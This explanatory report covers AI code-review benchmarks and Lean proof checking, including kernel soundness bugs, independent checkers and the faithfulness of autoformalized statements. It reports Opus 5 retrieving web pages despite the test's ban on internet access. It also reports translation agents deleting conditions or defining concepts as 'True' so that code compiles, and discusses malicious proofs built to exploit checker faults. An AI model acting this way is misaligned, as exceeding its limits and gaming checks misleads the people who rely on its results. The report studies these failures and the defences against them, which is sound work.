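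Changes that mix source code, tests and configuration were harder to review than uniform ones. Pull requests that fix an earlier bug were harder too, with an odds ratio of 0.521. Yang and colleagues suggest that a bot reviewing a fix mainly checks whether the fix works and checks less for what else it breaks.

Repository size had no detectable effect once the model controlled for diff size, so the amount of surrounding code does not seem to be a problem in itself, at least among the public projects. Whether a bug depends on evidence outside the diff matters more. These associations do not prove cause, and an LLM decided which bugs were visible in the diff. Its labels agreed with human labels reasonably well, but less closely than the judges' verdicts did.

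### Opening the faulty file and missing the bug

Yang and colleagues also traced where the six strongest models went wrong.

| What the bot did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Opened the file that contained the bug | 95.6% |
| Commented on that file | 80.2% |
| Identified the bug | 56.2% |

In 4.4% of runs the bot never opened the faulty file. In another 15.4% it opened the file but did not comment on it, and in 24% it commented but did not identify the bug. About nine in ten misses therefore happened after the bot had opened the file. A bot can only guess about a file it has not read, but opening the file does not ensure that it finds the bug. Similarly, the citation checkers in Verma's experiment accepted about half of the wrong citations even though they had received the cited pages.

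These figures probably make finding the evidence look easier than it is. The faulty file is usually one the pull request changed, so the bot hardly has to search for it. The breakdown does not show whether the bot opened the other files it needed. In the shop example, a bot could read the whole file containing `get_price` and never look at the invoice module. When the researchers read 20 tasks closely, many of the failures depended on code elsewhere in the repository or on how an outside library or protocol behaves.

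Some text in the repository was misleading. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was meant to do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

### Reading the repository and running the program

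In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 reviews code better when it can read the repository and run code. People rated its reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

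It makes sense that false alarms fell, since code can look wrong in a diff when a file outside the diff handles the problem. But OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each one helped.

Review bots that can both read and run code mostly read it. In CRBugBench, they spent 39% of their turns (steps in which a bot uses a tool) opening files, 36% searching or listing files, and about 8% running code. Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 6.9%.

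Opus 5 found a few bugs only by running code. In a task involving yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it retrieved about 25 archived web pages despite the test's restrictions on internet access, then ran the new code on some of them. The code found a video's ID on only two of the nine livestream pages it tried. In another task, Opus 5 installed missing development tools and built a small probe to prove that a needed file was absent from the published program. Opus 5 also worked for longer than its rivals. Half of its runs were still going at turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 Sol's had ended by turn 17, so its lead may come more from working longer than from running code.

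Developers can also search the repository automatically and paste the results into the bot's prompt, which is cheaper than letting it explore. Zhang and colleagues tried this with BM25, a standard search method that ranks pieces of code by the words they share with the change, and gave the bot the top three results. They report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's F1 score fell from 14.5 to 10.0 on a scale of 100, and conclude that badly chosen context can do serious harm.

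That result looks like a labelling mistake. The paper also gives recall separately for problems that need the diff, the file and the repository. Weighted by the number of problems at each level, Claude's recall with BM25 comes to 43.6%, but the table of overall results gives it as 35.8% and lists 43.6% under GPT-5.2. The table assigns all five models' BM25 results to the wrong models in this way. With the rows matched correctly, the three pasted results made almost no difference to the scores. Claude's goes from 14.5 to 14.6, and no model's changes by more than 0.7. Zhang and colleagues trace some wrong comments to irrelevant code in the prompt, so harm can occur, but it doesn't show in the overall scores.

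The change was much larger when Claude 4.5 Sonnet worked as an agent and chose what to open. Its precision rose from 8.7% to 39.9%, while its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. It made about one comment for every eleven pieces of changed code, down from nearly two per piece. The paper suggests that agents focus on tracing connections between files and overlook obvious local errors. But a bot that reported only its surest findings would produce similar figures.

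A bot that reads only the diff cannot find some bugs. In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested two bot designs, each with two OpenAI models, on 174 bugs from established Python projects. None of the four combinations caught any memory bugs, which developers usually diagnose from records of the running program. Recall was also low for bugs that made software hard to use or made it do the wrong thing. Pereira and colleagues explain that these often depend on the software's environment or on outside libraries. The evidence for each of these types is limited, though, because about 80% of the bugs were errors in the structure or logic of the code, which leaves around 35 for all the other types together.

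### More effort, broader prompts and several reviewers

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to find more bugs in the same pull request. The table shows each method's change in recall within five findings, averaged over the two kinds of public bug, and its cost relative to an ordinary review by the same model.

| Change | Model | Recall (percentage points) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort raised from low to maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna | about +21 | 23 times |
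| Prompt that encourages a fuller list of findings | Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.8 | 1.1 times |
| The same prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.3 | 0.9 times |
| The same prompt | Claude Opus 5 | −0.8 | 1.1 times |
| A second agent improves the first review | GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.2 | 2.1 times |
| Three independent reviews merged | GPT-5.6 Sol | +3.5 | 3.6 times |
| Five independent reviews merged | GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.7 | 5.5 times |
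| One agent hands out parts of the work to others | GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.2 | 3.6 times |

The broader prompt was the best value for the older models. With it, Opus 4.8 listed four or five findings instead of fewer than three, and the added findings sometimes included the known bug. Opus 5 already wrote long lists, and the prompt did not improve its results. Merging five reviews improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results slightly less than the broader prompt did and cost about six times as much.

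Delegating parts of the work lowered recall by 3.7 points for bugs that reviewers had caught and raised it by 6 points for bugs they had missed. With 500 tasks of each kind, differences of two or three points may well be chance, but a gap this large between the two effects suggests that delegation helps the bot find different bugs, rather than simply more.

Merging reviews by three different models gained 2.5 points over GPT-5.6 Sol alone, slightly less than the gain from merging three reviews by Sol. GitHub has had better results from mixing models, having rebuilt Copilot's reviewer so that several independent reviewers examine the same change and the system merges their findings. 송 (2026), in *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다*, reported that mixing models on a $3 budget raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%.

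CR-Bench measured the false alarms that CRBugBench leaves out. It tested GPT-5.2 with a single review of the diff and with a second pass, in which the model went over its own review to look for bugs it had missed. The second pass raised recall from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the share of comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial rose from 16% to 34%. The smaller GPT-5-mini gained more recall, from 18.4% to 27.6%, but ended up with more useless comments than useful ones. The second pass used the same diff as the first, so it added no new evidence.

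OpenAI varied how much computing its reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use on known problems in the company's own code. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious problems even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code. More computing mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in code written by OpenAI's Codex model than in code written by people. Its recall on model-written code also fell faster as the budget shrank, so a budget that is adequate for human code may be too small for model-written code. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. The same underlying model also wrote and reviewed this code, so shared blind spots could also explain the difference.

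This experiment probably overstates the reviewer's ability, because the known problems had all been reported by an earlier OpenAI reviewer and then confirmed by people. The set therefore leaves out anything the earlier reviewer could not find. OpenAI also tuned the deployed reviewer to favour precision, so it reports a finding only if the expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it. In everyday use, authors changed their code after 46% of its comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

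### Why one test gives 72% and another 21%

GitHub published its own test in October 2026. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the test as built on representative pull requests, with confirmed problems drawn from several sources. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, checked the leaderboard on 11 October. The top entry, a version of Copilot, had found 26% of the confirmed problems, and 87.8% of its findings were right.

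Detection rates were also low in other tests. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) gave eight leading models only the diffs of 350 pull requests, and they found 15% to 31% of the problems that human reviewers had flagged. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had agents search whole repositories instead of single pull requests, and the best run found 20.8% of the known bugs.

| Test | What the bot examines | What it has to find | Highest recall | Reported by |
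|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench | A pull request, with the repository | One bug that people confirmed | 71.9% | Yang and colleagues |
| AACR-Bench | A pull request, with or without more context | Every problem that engineers confirmed | 47.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CR-Bench | A diff and its description | One bug that came to light later | 32.8% | Pereira and colleagues |
| SWE-PRBench | A diff | Every problem that reviewers flagged | 31% | Kumar |
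| ReviewBench | A pull request | Every confirmed problem | 26% (top-ranked entry) | Foma |
| PROBE | A whole repository | Every bug fixed over 18 months | 20.8% | Paina and colleagues |

Some of the spread comes from the models, since CR-Bench used older ones than CRBugBench, but what counts as a hit matters at least as much. If a pull request contains one serious bug and nine minor problems, and a bot reports only the serious bug, its recall is 100% when the answer key lists only that bug but 10% when the key lists all ten problems. A score for finding one known bug is therefore a poor measure of how much a bot misses. Companies that sell review bots report different results even for the same repositories. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* describes a tool that scored 82% in its maker's test and 45% in a rival's.

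PROBE shows how far an incomplete answer key can also distort precision. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Measured against this list, no configuration had a precision above 8.1%, but most of the unmatched findings were real bugs that nobody had fixed. A panel of LLM judges, told to demonstrate each bug on the actual code, confirmed about 85% of a sample. The researchers graded 180 findings themselves and agreed with 93% of the panel's clear verdicts.

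The researchers estimate that even a program that found exactly the bugs maintainers will fix over five to ten years would have a precision of only 26% to 47%, because many of those fixes haven't been made yet.

The size of the task also affects recall. When an agent received a whole repository and a simple prompt, it reported a handful of findings and recovered less than 1% of the known bugs. The researchers then divided the projects into 740 small sets of files and ran a separate session on each, with a description of the project and a map of which functions call which. Recall rose roughly tenfold, to about 8%. The agents could open the entire repository in both set-ups, so the gain did not come from access to more code. They did more work in the second set-up, though, and the cost of running Claude Sonnet 5 rose from $94 to $421. Most of the gain remained when the sessions used a minimal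 prompt without the description and the map.

The agents and the maintainers found different kinds of bug. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up about 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where the program doesn't handle an input it should support, made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes. Similarly, models detected contradictions more readily than missing support when checking citations. The maintainers' fixes also included a larger share of bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% against 4.7%) or that somebody has to see on the screen (3.8% against 0.7%).

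Running more bots does not fully make up for this, because different models tend to miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked how often other models found the same known bugs. The other models found a bug 87% of the time if all nine runs had found it, and 5% of the time if none had.

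## What does a proof assistant check, and what if the checker is wrong?

A proof assistant checks that every inference in a proof follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems it uses. If the checking program has a fault, it can accept a proof of something false. In July 2026, this happened to Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Users can guard against such faults by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

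### How Lean checks an inference

LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares proofs with functions in ordinary programs. A function's type specifies what it accepts and returns. In Lean, a mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that accepts any proof of P and returns a proof of Q.

Suppose *f* is a proof of "P implies Q" and *g* is a proof of "Q implies R". To prove "P implies R", we write a function that takes a proof *p* of P and returns *g*(*f*(*p*)). Checking it takes two steps:

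1. *f* accepts proofs of P, and *p* is one, so *f*(*p*) is a proof of Q.
2. *g* accepts proofs of Q, and *f*(*p*) is one, so *g*(*f*(*p*)) is a proof of R.

If we swap the functions and write *f*(*g*(*p*)), the check fails, because *g* needs a proof of Q and *p* is a proof of P.

People and AI systems write long proofs as short commands, such as an instruction to simplify an equation, and Lean expands them into the full proof object. The software that expands them is large and may have bugs, but these can't normally produce a false theorem because a small separate program, the kernel, checks the finished object.

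The kernel checks each application of a function to an input. This is the finest unit of checking in use, because an application contains no smaller steps. The kernel also has all the evidence it needs for each check, since it has the exact statement of whatever theorem the proof applies.

For example, suppose a lemma holds only for odd numbers, and a proof applies it to *n* without showing that *n* is odd. A reader who half remembers the lemma could easily miss this. In Lean, the lemma is a function that requires a proof of oddness as an input, so the kernel rejects the step if that input is missing, even if the lemma is on the right topic. The models in Verma's experiment, by contrast, accepted wrong pages that were on the right topic.

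Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, describes a recent case of a small mistake in unchecked work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code. With so few retractions, the lack of Lean code in all three could be chance, but a sign error is the kind of mistake the kernel catches if the code covers the step.

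### The checks in Lean's manual

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of checks, each of which takes less on trust than the one before. How many of these checks to run depends on who wrote the proof. The manual calls a proof attempt honest if its author is trying to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes. An attempt is malicious if its code is meant to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

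| Check | What it adds | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a complete proof of this theorem | The imported files contain no gaps or unsound axioms, and their authors are honest |
| List of axioms | Finds gaps and extra axioms in anything the theorem depends on | The authors of the imported files are honest |
| Rechecking stored proofs | Finds theorems that got into the stored files without a proper kernel check | The files are well formed, and no code has tampered with the computer or with how the statement reads |
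| Comparator with independent checkers | Protects against malicious proofs, and against faults in some of the checkers | The statement is the intended one, Lean's logic is sound, comparator and its sandbox work, and no fault affects every checker |

The check marks apply only to the theorem beside them. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill it in later. If theorem B depends on lemma A, and the proof of A is `sorry`, B still gets its check marks.

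The command `#print axioms` exposes the gap by listing every axiom, or statement accepted without proof, that the theorem depends on. Lean treats each `sorry` as an axiom. The list for a finished proof should contain at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic. If a proof relies on compiled code rather than the kernel for a long calculation, the list includes an additional axiom.

Lean saves finished proofs in files, and a tool called lean4checker replays those files through the kernel. This catches programs that added a theorem to the files without having the kernel check it. But lean4checker uses the same kernel, so it would repeat any mistake the kernel makes.

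Comparator starts from a "challenge" file, where someone the user trusts has written the statement without its proof. It builds the proposed proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports the result as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it checks that the proved statement matches the challenge and replays the proof. It has to compare the statements because Lean code can redefine notation, so a malicious file could display one theorem and prove another.

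The replay can use the official kernel, an independent checker or both. The main independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. The manual's instructions call for external checkers, but nanoda is switched off in the sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index.

The later checks examine more evidence, such as the imported files and the challenge, or repeat the same work with other software, but none uses a smaller unit than the check marks do. The check marks and the list of axioms will usually be enough to catch a near-miss error in an honest proof. The current edition of the Lean Language Reference recommends always using comparator for anything that may be malicious.

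### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has found no exception.

According to the timeline in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof that Lean accepted on 25 July 2026. It was produced with AI assistance and contained no `sorry`. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove, and reported it. Anything follows from a falsehood, so a kernel that accepts a proof of "False" can be made to accept any theorem. The developers posted a repair within an hour.

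The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. De Moura, who created Lean, calls this a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. An honest author was unlikely to run into the mistake, because an earlier stage of Lean rejects such definitions before they reach the kernel, but Kumar's file bypassed that stage.

Some people suggested restricting the features of Lean that made the bypass possible. De Moura rejected this, because the design depends on the kernel not having to trust the software that feeds it. The restriction also wouldn't stop an attacker from writing the stored files directly.

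The release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned that a malicious proof could exploit the fault even when the user followed the recommended procedure and ran comparator. If comparator uses only the official kernel, it repeats the kernel's mistake.

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. Nanoda did not have the same fault, so adding it should have helped, but this copy had an unrelated one. Bailey's project had already repaired that fault, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the overlap was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

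It was the second kernel fault that month. Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the first fault did not affect comparator, because exploiting it required malicious code to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator runs the two in separate processes.

### Does a second checker help?

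Lawrence Paulson, a developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, used the episode to question the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Rechecking also requires the system to store every proof in full, which Paulson compares to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare doesn't start either. He prefers an older design, in which the kernel's fixed set of inference rules is the only way to create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards.

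De Moura draws the opposite conclusion from the same event, noting that the false proof needed two different faults in two programs. Later evidence mostly supports this view. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every mistake in the first batch, which the developers had repaired by 1 August. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), which covers repairs released on 21 August, gives more mixed evidence. Nanoda caught two more false proofs that OpenAI's agent had built around one kernel fault, but accepted a false proof based on another fault.

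So independent checkers do catch proofs that the kernel wrongly accepts, which partly answers Paulson's objection. But these proofs were attacks by people looking for faults, so they don't show how often a second checker would matter in ordinary use.

How much a second checker adds depends on how differently it works. A third program, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel in July because its author had copied that part of the kernel's design. If two checkers had unrelated faults and each wrongly accepted one in a thousand proofs containing accidental errors, both would accept about one in a million. We can't multiply the chances this way for deliberate errors, because someone who knows both faults can build a single proof that uses both.

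There is little sign so far that AI systems exploit checker bugs on their own. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean and has followed such bugs closely, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit one in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. However, a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

### More kernels, and kernels with proofs

The developers responded by adding checkers and testing them in public. The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that collects independent checkers for Lean proofs and runs them on test cases, including the July exploit. It had 36 checkers by early December 2026. The online version of comparator now runs nanoda by default.

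De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Lean has come with four additional kernels since October: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The command `lake check --paranoid` rechecks a project with all of them. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, instead of possibly giving a wrong answer.

Unlike the earlier checkers, con-leche has a proof of its own reliability. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning a way to interpret them all as sets so that every theorem is true. "False" is not true in any model, so con-leche's checking method can never accept a proof of it, provided that set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like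 the one in July and flaws in the part of Lean's logic that con-leche accepts.

This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. A kernel fault could in principle have let a mistake through, but only if the proof triggered that fault.

The guarantee also applies only to con-leche's source code, not to the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same method. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to exist in the Rust compiler as well, so checking a proof with both programs gives some protection against compiler bugs.

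The extra checking can be fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But de Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to external kernels won't scale to the largest projects. One existing project has more than 50 million lines of code, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines.

### Checking 17 million lines

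On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The case for its correctness rests on the theorem's statement, which anyone with the right training can read, and on programs that checked everything else.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Mathlib's version fits on one line of code. In ordinary notation, it reads:

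For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

This statement was in Mathlib well before the proof, so nobody could have shaped it to fit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The certification follows four criteria from the Xena post: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that exact statement, and the proof is valid.

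Very large proofs can be hard even to compile. When Xena's author tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof and getting the same exported file.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how the checks stood on the evening of the release:

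| Check | Result at 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
| Replay every file through the official kernel | All accepted |
| Run lean4lean on every file | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit |
| Run nanoda on the full exported proof | Accepted in about 28 minutes on 80 threads |
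| Run con-leche on the full exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| Match the proved statement to the challenge with con-leche | Match |
| Run comparator from start to finish | Still running |
| Run the official kernel on the exported proof | Still running |

Checking the Mathlib files guards against tampered definitions. If somebody had altered the library's definition of the zeta function, the one-line statement would look the same but mean something else.

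The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it and accepted the proof. By the time the communities issued their statement, the official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had also accepted the exported proof, and comparator had confirmed the match. The other checkers matter because Alpöge works for the company whose model wrote con-leche.

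The export was 62 gigabytes of plain data, which cannot run code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checkers while they read it. For a false proof to be accepted, all of these programs would have had to fail on the same file, including two whose method has been proved never to accept a false proof.

### Errors that formalization exposed

Lean can also check proofs published long ago. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups, which are mathematical descriptions of symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents directed by the company's staff had produced in 24 days.

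Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and missing hypotheses. A missing hypothesis is much like the lemma for odd numbers, in that the author states a result for every case but proves it only for some. Mathematicians may then use the result in later articles where it doesn't apply. Axiom judged 34 departures from the published record noteworthy.

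The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification of finite simple groups. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe proving it by a different route.

These errors had remained in a literature that specialists had used for decades, which is good evidence that checking every inference catches near misses that careful readers overlook. But when the kernel rejects a step, somebody still has to work out whether the claim is false or the author merely left something out, and then find a repair. The count of 34 depends on what Axiom considered noteworthy, so it is a poor guide to how often published proofs contain serious errors.

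The classification is harder to trust than the Riemann hypothesis in one respect. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, and the kernel can't check whether those definitions describe the groups mathematicians have in mind.

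## Can a computer-checked proof prove the wrong theorem?

Yes. The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement but never receives the ordinary sentence the statement is supposed to express. If someone mistranslates the sentence, the kernel can accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

A faithful formalization is a formal statement that means the same as the ordinary-language original. Language models now write many formal statements, a task called autoformalization. Developers often report how many of these statements compile, meaning that Lean processes the code without errors. When a statement has `sorry` in place of a proof, compiling shows only that Lean recognizes every name and that the types match.

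### Three versions of one theorem

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, all of which compile. The theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included.

Below, *K* is a compact set of real numbers and *f* is a function continuous on *K*. The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

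| Version | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If *K* ≠ ∅, then ∃*x* ∈ *K* ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | If *K* has any points, one of them gives *f* its largest value on *K* |
| Missing condition | ∃*x* ∈ *K* ∀*y* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | Some point of *K* gives *f* its largest value, even if *K* is empty |
| Swapped order | If *K* ≠ ∅, then ∀*y* ∈ *K* ∃*x* ∈ *K*: *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) | For each point of *K*, some point of *K* has a value at least as large |

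The version with the missing condition is false, because an empty set has no point at which *f* could be largest. It is also the most literal translation of the English sentence, which doesn't say that the set has any points because mathematicians take that for granted. A sound kernel will never accept a proof of this version, so somebody may notice the mistake when trying to prove it.

The swapped version is true but trivial. For each *y* we can choose *x* = *y*, and then *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) because the two sides are equal. The same argument works for *f*(*x*) = *x* on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, where *f* has no largest value. The kernel will accept this one-line proof and give the same verdict as it would for a proof of the extreme value theorem.

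Trivial truths like this occur in practice. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 formal statements that a system had written for mathematics problems and then proved. About 74% were true and non-trivial, but the paper estimates that only 43% were faithful, a rough figure based on one person's reading of 45 examples. For a problem whose answer was 129, one statement was that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

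### Repairing code until it compiles

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the share of translations into Lean that compile overstates the share that are faithful. AI systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks, without proving them. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it at least 9 out of 10.

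Their own system, an agent built on GPT-5.2, could get a draft from another model, look up names in Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but met the criterion for only 57.7%. That gap was 29.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 to 21.2 points for the seven systems that translated in a single attempt.

Most of the gap comes from wrong translations. Three reviewers read all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the criterion, and by majority judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. In a sample of 70 translations that met the criterion, an expert confirmed 67 as faithful. Correcting for the criterion's mistakes in both directions puts the agent's true rate of faithful translations at about 61%.

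The table shows how much depended on access to error messages. GPT-5.2 alone judged the two newer models in the last rows.

| System | Compiled | Met the criterion | Share of compiled translations that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages only | 89.4% | 55.9% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 with all tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 88% |
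| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 87% |

Error messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but they also increased the number of unfaithful translations that compiled from 9 to 76. The instructions told the agent to check the meaning, but the program didn't enforce this and let a run end as soon as the code compiled. An error message shows why code doesn't compile, but not whether it matches the textbook's meaning, so the agent can remove the error by deleting a condition or replacing a difficult object with a simpler one instead of correcting the translation.

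Longer repairs were less likely to meet the criterion. When error messages were available, 82.9% of runs with one or two steps met it, compared with 11.5% of runs with 19 to 24 steps. Some of this difference is probably because harder statements take more steps.

One of the agent's errors concerns an exercise about a nonempty set *G* of real *n* × *n* matrices. If *G* is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix *I*. The exercise assumes that every matrix in *G* has an inverse, so the proof is short: take any *A* in *G*, then *A*⁻¹ is in *G*, and so is *AA*⁻¹, which is *I*. The agent's version has these parts:

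- If *A* and *B* are in *G*, then *AB* is in *G*.
- If *A* is in *G*, then *A*⁻¹ is in *G*.
- Conclusion: *I* is in *G*.

This translation is wrong because Mathlib assigns an "inverse" to every square matrix, and uses the zero matrix when no true inverse exists. Let *G* contain only the zero matrix. The zero matrix's product with itself and its Mathlib inverse are both zero, so *G* meets both conditions but does not contain *I*. The formal statement is therefore false. Gemini gave it 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three reviewers. To catch the mistake, a checker needs to know how Mathlib defines the inverse, because the statement looks like an exact translation and doesn't show that definition.

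GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2, even without tools, and most of their remaining failures seem to be mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2. Two newer models reviewed the 54 translations it had rejected and found only 4 real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations it had accepted, so the overall error rates of the newer models are unknown. They may also have seen the textbooks in training, since the books are public.

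A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve, because errors become rarer. If a judge is wrong about 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful.

### Five files that compiled

Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, describes a system for judging whether the theorems in a paper are new. The system starts by translating each theorem into Lean, and at first it accepted any file that compiled. Porto found five kinds of failure, one after another, as the checks became stricter:

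1. **An empty file.** In the first run, all five translations were empty files, which compile without errors. Porto then required at least one definition or theorem.
2. **A placeholder.** A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all fractions or whole numbers. The file defined it simply as `True`. Porto then told the model more firmly not to trivialise definitions.
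3. **A definition without the theorem.** The model now defined congruent numbers correctly but left out the theorem about them.
4. **A gap in a definition.** Another file had `sorry` inside a definition on which the theorem relied, so the theorem was about something unspecified.
5. **Half a theorem.** A paper proved that one condition holds if and only if another does, but the Lean file stated only one direction.

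Simple programs can catch some of these. Running Lean's axiom-listing command on the definition itself would expose the `sorry`. But the file with half a theorem is correct Lean throughout, and nothing in it suggests that the other half is missing. Porto's guards examined the Lean file more and more closely, whereas the evidence for this failure is in the paper.

Porto read the seven translations that passed in the main study and judged four faithful. One of the other three defined a random event as the set of all possible outcomes, which makes the event certain to happen. Porto concludes that no automatic test can replace a human reader. The failures show this for tests that look only at the Lean file, but they don't rule out that an automated checker could do so by comparing the file with the paper.

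### Errors that disappear in translation

A translation can also be wrong because the translator corrects a mistake in the original. The kernel then checks only the corrected version, and the mistake goes unnoticed.

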